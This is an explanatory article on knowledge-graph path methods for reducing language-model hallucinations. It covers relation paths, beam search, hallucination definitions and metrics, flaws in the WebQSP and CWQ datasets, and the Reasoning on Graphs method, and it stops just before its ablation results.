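# Grounding language models' reasoning paths in a knowledge graph to reduce hallucinated answers

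## What is a knowledge graph, and how can a language model use one?

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as named links between things. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give fluent but false answers to factual questions, which researchers call hallucinations. Since 2023, several research groups have developed methods to reduce hallucinations by making the model base its answer on a chain of links in a knowledge graph. A reader can then check each step of the answer against the graph.

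### Triples, entities and relations

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple made up of an entity, a relation and a second entity, as in (Canberra, capital of, Australia). An entity is a person, place, work or other thing with its own entry in the database, and a relation is a named type of link. *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the entities as the nodes of a diagram and the relations as the edges between them. Direction matters, since Australia is not the capital of Canberra. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a graph as a set of triples (*e*, *r*, *e*′), where *e* and *e*′ are entities and *r* is a relation. A program can check whether a triple is in the set by looking it up, whereas a sentence of ordinary prose is harder to check.

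Much of the research on question answering uses Freebase, a graph that no longer exists as a live service. The company Metaweb launched it in 2007 as a database that anyone could edit, Google bought Metaweb in 2010, and the site closed on May 2, 2016. Its contents survive as a download, in which Chah (2017), in *freebase-triples*, counted 3.13 billion triples and about 52 million named entities. Nearly 60% of those triples were redundant or needlessly wordy, and researchers usually work with a reduced copy. The one that Luo and colleagues used has about 88 million entities, 20,000 relations and 126 million triples. (Chah counted only entities with a name, which probably explains the lower entity figure.)

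Two other large public graphs, Wikidata and DBpedia, still receive updates. Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation hosts and volunteers edit, held about 116 million items and 16 billion triples in 2025. DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, and OpenLink Software's *Announcing DBpedia Release 2025-06* (2025) reports 1.32 billion triples and 33.3 million entities. These totals are a poor measure of how many questions each graph can help answer, because many triples hold names, categories and other metadata. In the Freebase download, only about half a percent of the triples are about films.

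### Relation paths and reasoning paths

Luo and colleagues use a running example of a graph with two triples: (Alice, married to, Bob) and (Bob, father of, Charlie). If someone asks who Alice's child is, Alice is the topic entity, the entity in the question from which the search starts. No triple links her directly to a child, so the search has to take two hops, where a hop is one step along one triple. Questions that need more than one hop are called multi-hop questions.

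The sequence "married to, father of" is a relation path. It names relations and no people, much like a set of directions that could start from any address. Filling in the people gives a reasoning path:

Alice → married to → Bob → father of → Charlie

A single relation path can match many reasoning paths or none. If the graph also contains (Bob, father of, Dana), "married to, father of" leads from Alice to both Charlie and Dana. "Married to, mother of" leads nowhere from Alice, because the graph has no "mother of" triple starting at Bob. "Married to, father of" also leads nowhere from Charlie, who has no recorded spouse. A model can therefore propose a plausible relation path without remembering whom Alice married, but it needs the graph to determine whether that path leads anywhere.

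A reasoning path is valid when each of its steps is a triple in the graph. Many papers call such a path "faithful". A valid path can still lead to a wrong answer. If Charlie is Bob's son from an earlier marriage, every step of the path is true, but "Charlie" is the wrong answer to the question about Alice's child.

The number of hops also depends on how a graph's designers chose to record facts. In an example from Chah, Freebase records what Barack Obama is notable for by linking him to an unnamed intermediate node, and that node to "US President". A fact that fits in one short English sentence therefore takes two hops.

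### Beam search

Real graphs branch quickly. If every entity had 20 outgoing triples, there would be 8,000 three-hop paths from a single topic entity, and a popular entity can have far more than 20. Beam search is a general way of exploring such a space without examining all of it. At each step the program extends every partial solution it has kept, scores the extensions, and keeps only the best few. The number it keeps is the beam width, and discarding the rest is called pruning. Here is a toy search with a beam width of 2, in which the score of a path is the product of the scores of its steps:

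1. The options for the first step are A (0.40), B (0.35) and C (0.25). The search keeps A and B and prunes C.
2. The best continuation of A scores 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, and the best continuation of B scores 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21.
3. The search returns B's continuation, although C's best continuation would have scored 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24.

With a width of 1, the search would have followed A alone and returned 0.20. A width of 3 would have found the true best path but required more scoring. In the graph with 20 triples per entity, a width of 3 means scoring at most 20 + 60 + 60 = 140 extensions instead of 8,000 complete paths. However, the search permanently discards any path whose first step scores too low to be kept.

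### Why models invent facts

A model without a graph or search tool answers from parametric knowledge, which is what its parameters (internal numbers) retained from training. Tests about well-known things can make this knowledge look more reliable than it is. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes this point and instead uses questions about very rare entities, such as which US station a particular Canadian reality series first aired on.

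In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a two-part explanation that starts with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows rules the model can learn, but birthdays don't. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small correction terms, the share of a model's generated statements that are false is at least twice its error rate at sorting true statements from false ones. If a birthday never appeared in training, the model can only guess whether a given date is correct and will be wrong half the time. By this bound, almost any date it generates for that birthday will be wrong. By a related argument, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

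The other part concerns incentives. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

How often a model guesses depends heavily on who trained it and when. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on questions beyond their knowledge and measured what share of their failures were wrong answers rather than refusals. The share was 98–99% for GPT-4.1, 3–4% for the small GPT-5 models, and an average of 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. Developers can therefore largely train models not to invent answers, at least on short questions, but a refusal still leaves the user without the fact.

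A model sometimes fails to recall a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking", or writing intermediate text before the answer. The test of recall was strict, since a model had to answer four questions about each fact, two of them asked in reverse. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly accessible. Developers probably give Wikipedia special weight in training, so models likely lack a larger share of the facts in a company's private records or a specialist database.

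### Why errors compound over several hops

A question that needs several facts is harder than any one of its parts. If *p*₁ is the chance of getting the first hop right, and each later *p* is the chance of getting that hop right given that the earlier ones were, then the chance of getting the whole chain right is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning*, show how per-hop accuracy compounds over a chain when models read their facts from supplied text, but the arithmetic is the same for models that recall them. At 90% accuracy per hop, a four-hop chain succeeds about 66% of the time.

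Measured results are fairly close to this. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 967 four-hop multiple-choice questions and also tests each hop separately, with the earlier answers filled in. Answering directly, GPT-5.4 scored between 85% and 87% on the first three hops and 66% on the fourth. Multiplying the four scores gives about 42%, and the model scored 49% on the full questions. Lucky guesses among the four options may account for some of the difference. When GPT-5.4 wrote out its reasoning first, it reached 71%. Each question also includes at least one calculation, so some of the failures are arithmetic errors.

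Compounding explains only part of the problem. Even when the models Gu and colleagues tested could answer all four parts of a question, their direct answers to the full question were right only about 60% of the time on average. Recalling facts and combining them seem to be separate abilities. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models struggled to combine, in a single pass, facts they could each recall, but did not have the same difficulty with facts placed in the prompt. This is a good reason to put the facts in the prompt, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, since Wan and colleagues found that accuracy also falls when the relevant facts are scattered through a long prompt full of distractions.

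### Ways to join a model to a graph

*Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?* (Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systems that use a graph to train a model, to help it while it answers, or to check what it has written. Path methods and two older approaches mainly help the model while it answers.

One way to use a knowledge graph is to have the model translate the question into a database query, usually in SPARQL, which the database then runs. For the question about Alice, the query would return every *y* such that (Alice, married to, *x*) and (*x*, father of, *y*) are both in the graph. A correct query returns exactly what the graph contains, and it can express things a simple chain cannot, such as "how many" or "the oldest". But a query returns nothing if it has faulty syntax or uses a relation name that is not in the graph, which Luo and colleagues (2023)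 considered a frequent problem.

The other is triple retrieval. A program finds the entities mentioned in the question, fetches triples about them and pastes these into the prompt as text. Agrawal and colleagues cite KAPING, a 2023 system, as an example. This works with almost any model and avoids syntax errors. But a loose collection of triples doesn't capture how the facts connect. The triples about Alice include her marriage but not Bob's children, so the prompt may lack the fact needed for the second hop.

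In path methods, the model proposes or chooses a chain of relations, and the graph determines which chains exist. The model writes less than it would for a full query, and the facts it retrieves are already connected. Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations* that graphs also let a user trace an answer back to the triples it came from, though this helps only if the triples are correct. They warn that placing facts in a prompt gives little control over how the model uses them. Path methods that end with a written answer have the same weakness.

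The usual alternative to these methods is text retrieval, which needs no graph. A search program compares the question with a large collection of documents and places the best-matching passages in the prompt ahead of the question. Text retrieval can cover more facts because far more has been written in prose than entered into any graph. But it can miss facts needed for multi-hop questions, because the passage needed for a later hop may share no words with the question. For example, a page about Bob's children may not mention Alice. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) tested retrieval on 2,417 multi-hop questions, using a judge model to check whether the retrieved passages contained the fact needed for each hop. They did for only 49.1% of the hops, and the rate was lower for later hops. The search missed the right passage for 30.7% of the hops. In other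 cases, it found the right passage, but the judge still could not answer the hop from the retrieved text.

The three main path methods differ in when the model consults the graph. In the first, the model proposes a whole relation path, and a program then looks it up in the graph. In the second, the model starts at the topic entity and chooses one hop at a time from the links in the graph, while beam search keeps the best few paths. In the third, the model writes a full reasoning path under constrained decoding, in which software blocks any next word that would take the path outside the graph.

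## What counts as a hallucination, and how is it measured?

Researchers who develop path methods often report large cuts in hallucination, but they use the word for several different faults. A model may write a path containing a step that is not in the graph, give a wrong answer, or give a right answer that has nothing to do with the path it wrote. A method can fix one of these faults without fixing the others, so a reported reduction is hard to interpret without knowing which faults were counted.

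### Wrong answers and invalid paths

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, use the broadest definition. Their method has the model explore the graph one hop at a time with beam search. When they sorted its errors, they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination except refusals and badly formatted output. They acknowledge that this groups different faults together. The definition treats misreading the question the same as inventing a fact. It is easy to apply because it needs only a list of expected answers, but those answers must be right.

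*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a reasoning path that is not fully in the graph, whatever answer the model then gives. Its "zero hallucination" result therefore doesn't rule out wrong answers, and the paper's best system found no right answer to about 24% of the questions in the harder of its two main datasets.

They also report a "faithful reasoning ratio", which is the share of correct answers whose path is in the graph. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and writes a valid path for 45 of those 60. Its ratio is 75%, however many of the paths for the 40 wrong answers were made up. The ratio therefore measures how often a right answer comes with an invented justification, not how often the model invents paths overall.

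### True statements that are not in the graph

A reasoning step can be true even if it is missing from the graph. In *On Exploring the Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, Lo, Tsai and colleagues (2023) took 100 random triples from DBpedia and hid either the second entity or the relation. They asked three OpenAI models to fill the gap from memory, then labeled the results by hand and averaged them over 10 attempts. A completed triple had to be in DBpedia under the same name to count toward "hard" accuracy, but only had to be factually correct to count toward "soft" accuracy.

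| Measure | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden entity, hard accuracy | 48.2% | 64.5% | 68.1% |
| Hidden entity, soft accuracy | 54.6% | 67.2% | 87.3% |
| Hidden relation, hard accuracy | 47.6% | 53.8% | 48.6% |
| Hidden relation, soft accuracy | 87.4% | 82.6% | 90.2% |

A strict check against the graph would reject about half of GPT-4's relations, while a fact check would reject about a tenth. Part of the gap comes from wording: if a model writes "bornIn" where DBpedia has "birthPlace", the fact is correct, but a program looking up that relation would find nothing. In other cases, DBpedia lacks the fact. All three models wrote that Tim Burton was educated at the California Institute of the Arts, which is true but was not in the graph. These models are old, and current ones would probably score higher on both measures. The two checks would still give different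 results wherever a graph is incomplete or uses an unexpected name for a relation.

Lo and colleagues sort the errors they saw into two types. A content hallucination is a relation that doesn't exist or isn't factual, such as (Kate Winslet, spouse, Jamie Foxx). An ontology hallucination breaks the graph's schema, the rules about what kinds of thing each relation can link. Their example is (Reading, Berkshire, location, Jamie Foxx), where "location" has to lead to a place but Foxx is a person. A program can detect ontology hallucinations by comparing the types of the entities with the schema, without using any facts about Reading or Foxx. This check would miss the false marriage, because the schema allows one person to be the spouse of another.

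The accuracy figures above do not separate the two types. Lo and colleagues measured schema violations alone in another experiment, where they gave the models a news article and asked for a path linking two entities mentioned in it. With a single prompt, 34% of the relations in text-davinci-003's paths violated the schema, compared with 31% for ChatGPT and 18% for GPT-4. The models wrote these paths from memory and the article. A method that takes its relations from the graph avoids most such errors, as long as the graph follows its own schema.

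### Answers that the facts do not support

Even with a valid path, a model may give an answer that does not follow from it. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a "derivability check". A program uses similar questions from a training set to predict which relations a question asks about. It then follows those relations through the triples supplied to the model and checks whether they lead to an answer.

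A supported answer can still be wrong. Among questions whose answers passed the check, the answers were completely right for 78.7% on WebQSP and 52.0% on ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), two standard datasets. A common reason for failure is that the program predicted the wrong relations or conditions for the question. On WebQSP, its predictions matched the human annotators' choices for only 79.3% of the questions that passed. In those failures, the answer follows from real triples that are wrong for the question.

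Researchers who build hallucination detectors also have to choose a definition. The detector in *KG-Guard* (2026) learns from records that pair a system's predicted answers with a dataset's expected ones, so its definition is closer to the one in *Think-on-Graph* than to one based on whether an answer is supported.

### Two published cases

JaMarcus Russell is a former American football player from Mobile, Alabama. Luo and colleagues asked a version of their Graph-constrained Reasoning system with the constraints removed where he is from. It wrote this path:

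JaMarcus Russell → place of birth → Tampa

The model then answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is correct. It seems to have recalled the answer directly and produced the path separately. The path would mislead anyone who used it to check the answer.

The other case comes from a comparison between ChatGPT, reasoning step by step from memory, and a method that looks up relation paths in Freebase. The question begins "Where is the home stadium" and describes the team only as the winner of the 1946 World Series. ChatGPT identified the team as the St. Louis Cardinals and answered "Sportsman's Park", where the Cardinals played in 1946. The researchers presented this as a hallucination because the expected answer is Busch Stadium.

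The question's present tense favors Busch Stadium, so it is reasonable to mark the answer wrong. But ChatGPT did not invent anything, since it answered as though the question were about 1946 and each of its statements was true. The owners renamed Sportsman's Park "Busch Stadium" in 1953, before the team moved to a new stadium of that name in 1966. The path method also retrieved Roger Dean Stadium, the Cardinals' spring training ground in Florida, through the same relation as Busch Stadium. The path alone did not show which was the home stadium, so the answer still depended on the model.

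| Test | "Mobile, Alabama", after a path to Tampa | "Sportsman's Park" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer differ from the expected one? | No | Yes |
| Is a step missing from the graph? | Yes | Probably, though ChatGPT wrote sentences, not triples |
| Does a step break the schema? | No | No |
| Does the answer fail to follow from the model's own steps? | Yes | No |
| Is any statement in the output false? | Yes | No |

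A researcher who counts wrong answers and one who counts false statements would each record one hallucination in these two cases, but they would attribute it to different models.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

In both cases, the answer is a few words long. A paragraph can mix true and false statements, so marking the whole paragraph right or wrong loses most of the information. The usual solution is to split the text into small claims and check each one.

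Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *FActScore*, which they tested on short biographies. A language model breaks the text into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information. For each fact, a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and a model judges whether they support it. The score is the share of facts that are supported:

FActScore = supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer

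The sentence "Canberra, the capital of Australia, was founded in 1913 and lies on Sydney Harbour" makes three claims, and the last is false, so it scores 67%. When human annotators scored ChatGPT's biographies this way, the average was 58%. The measure doesn't penalize omissions, so a single safe sentence can score 100%. It also leaves refusals out of the average, so a model can score well by writing only about people it can describe accurately.

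Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) developed SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. SAFE also splits the answer into claims, then rewrites each one to stand alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and drops claims irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a model generates a series of Google searches and assesses whether the results support it. On about 16,000 claims that people had already labeled, SAFE's labels matched theirs 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. Automated checking of this kind seems to be at least as reliable as hired annotators, although neither is close to perfect.

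To deal with omissions, Wei and colleagues combine precision with a measure of how much the answer covers. If an answer has *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, and a user wants about *K* facts, then

precision = *S* ÷ (*S* + *N*), recall = the smaller of *S* ÷ *K* and 1

and the final score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). With 40 supported claims, 10 unsupported ones and *K* = 64, precision is 80%, recall is 62.5% and the score is about 70%. The choice of *K* is a judgment about how long a good answer should be.

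Both tools compare an answer with Wikipedia or the web, not with the graph that supplied its facts. They will mark a claim as false if the model faithfully repeats an outdated triple, and as supported if the model adds a true fact from memory. This makes them useful alongside checks on paths. But most tests of path methods use questions with short answers, which researchers grade with much simpler scores.

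### The WebQSP and CWQ datasets

Two datasets, WebQSP and CWQ, dominate this research. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) counted around 30 papers between 2023 and 2025 that used one or both. WebQSP, released in 2016, grew out of an earlier collection of questions taken from Google's search suggestions. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk found the answers, and WebQSP's creators added database queries that retrieve them from Freebase. The question about JaMarcus Russell is in WebQSP's test set.

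CWQ followed in 2018. Its creators used a program to add conditions to WebQSP's queries and generate a stilted question from each result, then paid workers to rephrase the questions. The World Series question has the layered form typical of CWQ. The figures below come from *Enrich-on-Graph* (2025).

| | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 2,826 | 27,639 |
| Test questions | 1,628 | 3,531 |
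| One hop | 65% | 41% |
| Two hops | 35% | 38% |
| Three or four hops | 0% | 21% |
| More than one expected answer | 49% | 29% |

About two thirds of the questions in WebQSP need only one hop, though researchers often use it as evidence of multi-hop reasoning. Good results on it are therefore weak evidence that a method prevents errors from compounding along a chain.

Searching all of Freebase is slow, so many researchers use a small extract of the graph prepared for each question. Jwa and colleagues found that the commonly used extracts contain none of the expected answers for 19% of CWQ's test questions. If a system working from these extracts answers one of those questions correctly, it must have drawn on parametric knowledge or guessed. The extracts also leave out dates and numbers, although 28.6% of CWQ questions involve a date, a number, an ordering or some other literal value.

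### What Hits@1, Hit and F1 can show

Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the first answer given is right. Hit is the share for which any answer given is right. F1 takes the whole list into account by combining precision, the share of the given answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that are given:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is "Who are Bob's children?" and the expected answers are Charlie and Dana.

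| Answer given | Hits@1 | Hit | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, Dana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Charlie | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Erin, Charlie, Dana, Frank | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The last answer includes two invented children but still gets a perfect Hit score. Its F1 score is lower, but by the same amount as that of the answer that left out Dana, so anyone interested in hallucination needs to see precision separately.

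The choice of score can change which method looks better. Jwa and colleagues gave seven open models either a compact set of triples chosen by their own method or up to 100 triples chosen by an existing one, SubgraphRAG. On WebQSP, SubgraphRAG scored slightly higher on Hit (78.6% against 77.0%), but the models gave the complete expected set of answers for only 43.9% of questions with SubgraphRAG's triples, against 54.1% with the compact set. In the results Luo and colleagues compiled for *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, asking ChatGPT to reason step by step raised its Hit on WebQSP from 59.3% to 73.5% but lowered its F1 from 43.5% to 38.5%. Longer responses probably mention more candidate answers, which gives them more chances of a hit.

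Scores from different papers are less comparable than they look in the tables. Sun and colleagues reported 82.6% on WebQSP for Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 and called the measure Hits@1. Luo and colleagues list the same number in a column headed Hit, beside their own system's 92.6%. If the 82.6% counts only top answers and the 92.6% counts a correct answer anywhere in the output, some of the 10-point gap comes from the scoring.

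Like the tests described in the first section, all three scores give zero to both a refusal and a confidently invented answer, so two models with the same Hit can pose very different risks. Jwa and colleagues also use a score that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. A system with 70 right and 30 wrong answers scores 40, while one with 60 right, 5 wrong and 35 refusals scores 55, even though the first has the higher Hit. None of these scores takes the reasoning path into account, so the answer about JaMarcus Russell would count as a complete success.

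### Errors in the datasets

Every short-answer score discussed so far is reliable only if the expected answers are right. *CBench* (2021) warned early on of erroneous entries in automatically generated question sets and noted that answers stored without a query cannot be updated automatically when facts change.

Zhang and colleagues carried out the most extensive audit, covering more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets. Two reviewers examined each question independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 52% of 100 sampled WebQSP questions correct, and 49.3% of 300 sampled CWQ questions. Allowing only for sampling error, the true figures probably lie between 42% and 62% for WebQSP and between 44% and 55% for CWQ. Results for the other datasets ranged from 20% to almost 99%.

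The faults they describe are of several kinds:

- **Wrong answers.** The expected answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005. For a CWQ question about a time zone, the expected answers are forms of government.
- **Stale answers.** The president of Peru "now" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, and Khloé Kardashian's husband is Lamar Odom, whom she divorced the same year.
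- **Ambiguous questions.** "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could refer to several athletes or to a character in *The Great Gatsby*. A question about "the book written by Charles Darwin" has 153 expected answers, including duplicates.
- **Questions with no factual answer.** One example is "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?"

The audit also has weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues were introducing a replacement dataset, which gave them a reason to be strict, and some of their corrections are doubtful. They reject a garbled CWQ question about the husband of the author of *Notes from My Travels* because they say the book doesn't exist. The book does exist, and its author, Angelina Jolie, was married to Brad Pitt, the expected answer. They also give 1995 as the year Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, although he returned a second time in 2001. The share of faulty questions may therefore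 be somewhat lower than they report. But many of the dataset entries they cite are plainly wrong, and other researchers have found similar problems. The error analysis in *GRASP* (2025), a system that writes database queries, includes questions for which the dataset's query and the model's query were both reasonable but gave different results.

Several systems score far above 52% on WebQSP, so they must match the expected answers to some of its faulty questions. If 48% of the questions are faulty, a system with a Hit of 92.6% must match the expected answer on faulty questions that make up at least 40.6% of the dataset (92.6 + 48 − 100). Some of these matches are harmless, because a system can give a sensible answer to an ambiguous question, but in others the system repeats an error. For example, a system that reads the same old copy of Freebase as the annotators will find Humala listed as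 president of Peru and score a point, while a model that correctly names a later president from memory will be marked wrong. Under the definition in *Think-on-Graph*, the second model has hallucinated. Stale questions therefore favor graph methods, but it is hard to know by how much because the audit doesn't give their share of WebQSP.

Scoring by exact wording adds more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues point out that a strict comparison with "Mobile" would reject "Mobile, Alabama", and that the dataset's answer to "What is the Australian dollar called?" is "AUD". On their new dataset, they used GPT-4o-mini to recheck every answer that failed the exact comparison. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy without a graph from 45.3% to 54.2%. Rechecking only failed answers can only raise a score, so a lenient judge would inflate it, but much of the increase is probably real.

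That new dataset, KGQAGen-10k, draws on Wikidata, and its creators judged 289 of 300 sampled questions to be correct. But Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, found that 9.4% of its test questions contain the answer word for word, and that the entity supplied as the starting point for the search often gives the answer away. Their own dataset, GTSQA, excludes such circular questions and stores a query with each question so that anyone can rerun it when Wikidata changes.

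Rerunning a query updates the answer only if someone has corrected the graph. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), a newer set of questions built partly from company filings, stale or incorrect graph data caused 30 (35%) of the errors that reviewers found. Ambiguous descriptions caused another 28%, which updating the graph would not fix.

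## How does a model propose a relation path and match it to the graph?

In 2023, Luo and colleagues introduced the first path method, proposing a whole relation path, with Reasoning on Graphs (RoG). This is the system that answered "Busch Stadium" in the World Series case above. Earlier systems also retrieved relation paths, but they used smaller models built for the purpose. RoG has a general language model write the paths before it receives any part of the graph.

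### How RoG answers a question

RoG works in three stages. The same model, LLaMA2-Chat-7B, does the planning and the answering.

1. Planning: the model receives the question and an instruction to write a valid relation path that would help answer it. It writes relation names in order, and the program keeps the three most probable paths.
2. Retrieval: a breadth-first search finds every reasoning path in the graph that matches one of those relation paths.
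3. Answering: the model receives the question again, along with all the retrieved reasoning paths, and lists the answers.

The search keeps a queue of partial paths, which at first holds only the topic entities. It takes a partial path from the queue, looks up which relation comes next in the proposal, and adds one longer path to the queue for every triple that continues the path with that relation. Once a path is as long as the proposal, the search saves it. For "married to, father of", the search goes from Alice to Bob, then from Bob to both Charlie and Dana, and saves two reasoning paths. It doesn't need to score or prune paths because it follows only one relation at each step, however many others an entity has.

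Luo and colleagues argue that relations make good plans because they change less often than entities. If someone adds a new child of Bob's to the graph, the same relation path will lead to that child without retraining.

### The "Northern District" question

One of the paper's examples asks, "What type of government is used in the country with Northern District?" The expected answer is "Parliamentary system". RoG proposed three relation paths, written in Freebase's three-part names, which give a subject area, a type of thing and a property:

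| | First relation | Second relation |
|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | location.administrative_division.first_level_division_of | government.form_of_government.countries |
| Path 2 | location.administrative_division.first_level_division_of | location.country.form_of_government |
| Path 3 | administrative_division.first_level_division_of | government.form_of_government.countries |

Path 1 led to this reasoning path, from which the model gave the expected answer:

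Northern District → first_level_division_of → Israel → form_of_government.countries → Parliamentary system

The last relation appears, from its name, to run from a form of government to the countries that have it, so the path follows it backward. RoG's published pseudocode follows triples only forward, but several of its examples work only if the search can go both ways. Paths 1 and 2 therefore seem to describe the same link in opposite directions. Path 3 repeats path 1 without the prefix "location.", which may be a misprint. If the model did write that name, an exact lookup would find nothing. The three proposals thus give only one route through the graph.

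ChatGPT, reasoning step by step without the graph, replied that "Northern District" did not identify a country and asked for more detail. Luo and colleagues present this as a lack of knowledge, but the comparison is not quite fair. They assume that the names in each question are already matched to entities in the graph, so RoG started from the entry for the Israeli district, while ChatGPT had only an ambiguous name.

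### How the model learns to write relation paths

Luo and colleagues start from a formula for the probability that the system gives answer *a* to question *q*, using graph *G*:

*P*(*a* | *q*, *G*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *q*, *z*, *G*) × *P*(*z* | *q*)

The sum runs over all possible relation paths *z*. *P*(*z* | *q*) is the probability that the model proposes path *z*, and the other factor is the probability that it gives answer *a* given what *z* retrieves. Suppose the model proposes "married to, father of" with probability 0.7 and "married to, mother of" with probability 0.3. It answers "Charlie" with probability 0.9 given the results of the first path, and with probability 0.1 given the second, which retrieves nothing. The total probability of "Charlie" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

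This sum is a target for training, which should raise the probability of the right answer. It has far too many terms to compute directly, because the extract of Freebase that Luo and colleagues used has 7,058 relations, which gives about 50 million possible sequences of two. When answering a real question, RoG puts the results of its three proposals into one prompt instead of computing the sum.

The way around this is to raise a lower bound on the probability instead. Let *Q*(*z*) be a distribution that puts its weight on relation paths that would be good for a given training question. Multiplying and dividing each term by *Q*(*z*) changes nothing:

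log *P*(*a* | *q*, *G*) = log Σ *Q*(*z*) × [*P*(*a* | *q*, *z*, *G*) × *P*(*z* | *q*) ÷ *Q*(*z*)]

The sum is now an average weighted by *Q*. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound:

log *P*(*a* | *q*, *G*) ≥ E[log *P*(*a* | *q*, *z*, *G*)] − KL(*Q*(*z*) ‖ *P*(*z* | *q*))

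E is the average over paths drawn from *Q*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's proposals are from *Q* and is zero when they match exactly. Training can raise the bound by making the model better at answering from good paths or more likely to propose them.

This still leaves the choice of *Q*. During training the right answer is known, so a program can search the graph for relation paths that link the topic entity to it. There may be a great many, so Luo and colleagues keep only the shortest ones, a set they call *Z*\*, and give each the same weight. *Q* is then fixed, and the only part of the divergence that training can change is

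planning loss = −(1 ÷ |*Z*\*|) × Σ log *P*(*z* | *q*), summed over the paths in *Z*\*

where |*Z*\*| is the number of shortest paths. This is ordinary language-model training: the model sees a question and learns to predict each successive piece of a relation path. The other half of the objective trains it to write the right answer when given the question and the retrieved paths.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

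The planning loss gives every shortest path equal weight, even if the path is irrelevant to the question. Suppose a training question asks where Immanuel Kant was born. He was born and died in Königsberg, so "place of birth" and "place of death" both reach the right answer in one hop. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 1.50. If it gives each 0.3, the loss falls to 1.20. Training therefore pushes the model to treat the two relations as equally good, although "place of death" would give the wrong answer for most other people.

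RoG's proposals include mistakes of this kind. For a question about where Edgar Allan Poe died, its third choice was "place of birth", which leads to Boston instead of Baltimore. For "what are the religions practiced in indonesia?", its top choice goes from Indonesia to people of Indonesian nationality and then to their religions. This path probably returns Islam, but only because of what Freebase records about individual Indonesians. The second choice uses the religions recorded for the country itself. Both paths have two hops, so they can't be distinguished by length.

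The number of spurious training paths is hard to determine. Luo and colleagues had 216,006 planning examples for 30,465 training questions, or about seven per question. Some of the extra examples are legitimate, since a question with two topic entities needs a path from each, and Freebase often has two names for the same link. But most questions need far fewer than seven.

The written explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. In an example from Luo and colleagues' table of faithful and interpretable reasoning, RoG was asked for Louisiana's time zone and correctly answered "Central Time Zone". It explained that Alexandria contains Louisiana, that the United States contains Alexandria, and that the United States is in the Central Time Zone. The first step reverses the relation, because Alexandria is a city in Louisiana. The search probably followed a "contained by" triple backward,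 and the model then read it forward. The last step is also flawed, because the same argument would put California in the Central Time Zone.

### How well RoG works

RoG's Hits@1 was 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ. The best earlier system in the paper's WebQSP comparison, DecAF, scored 82.1%. Luo and colleagues gave no CWQ score for DecAF, but *FiDeLiS* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024) lists it at 70.4%, well above RoG. RoG's F1 on WebQSP was 70.8%, lower than the 76.2% of the best system that writes database queries.

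Some of RoG's advantage over an ordinary language model comes from training on the datasets' questions, without using the graph. LLaMA2-Chat-7B scored 34.6% on CWQ without this training and 53.5% after Luo and colleagues trained it on questions and answers alone. That gain, which involved no relation paths, is about two thirds of the 28-point difference between the untrained model and RoG. On WebQSP, the share was a little under half.

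The paper's ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system, show what the paths contribute. All figures below are percentages.

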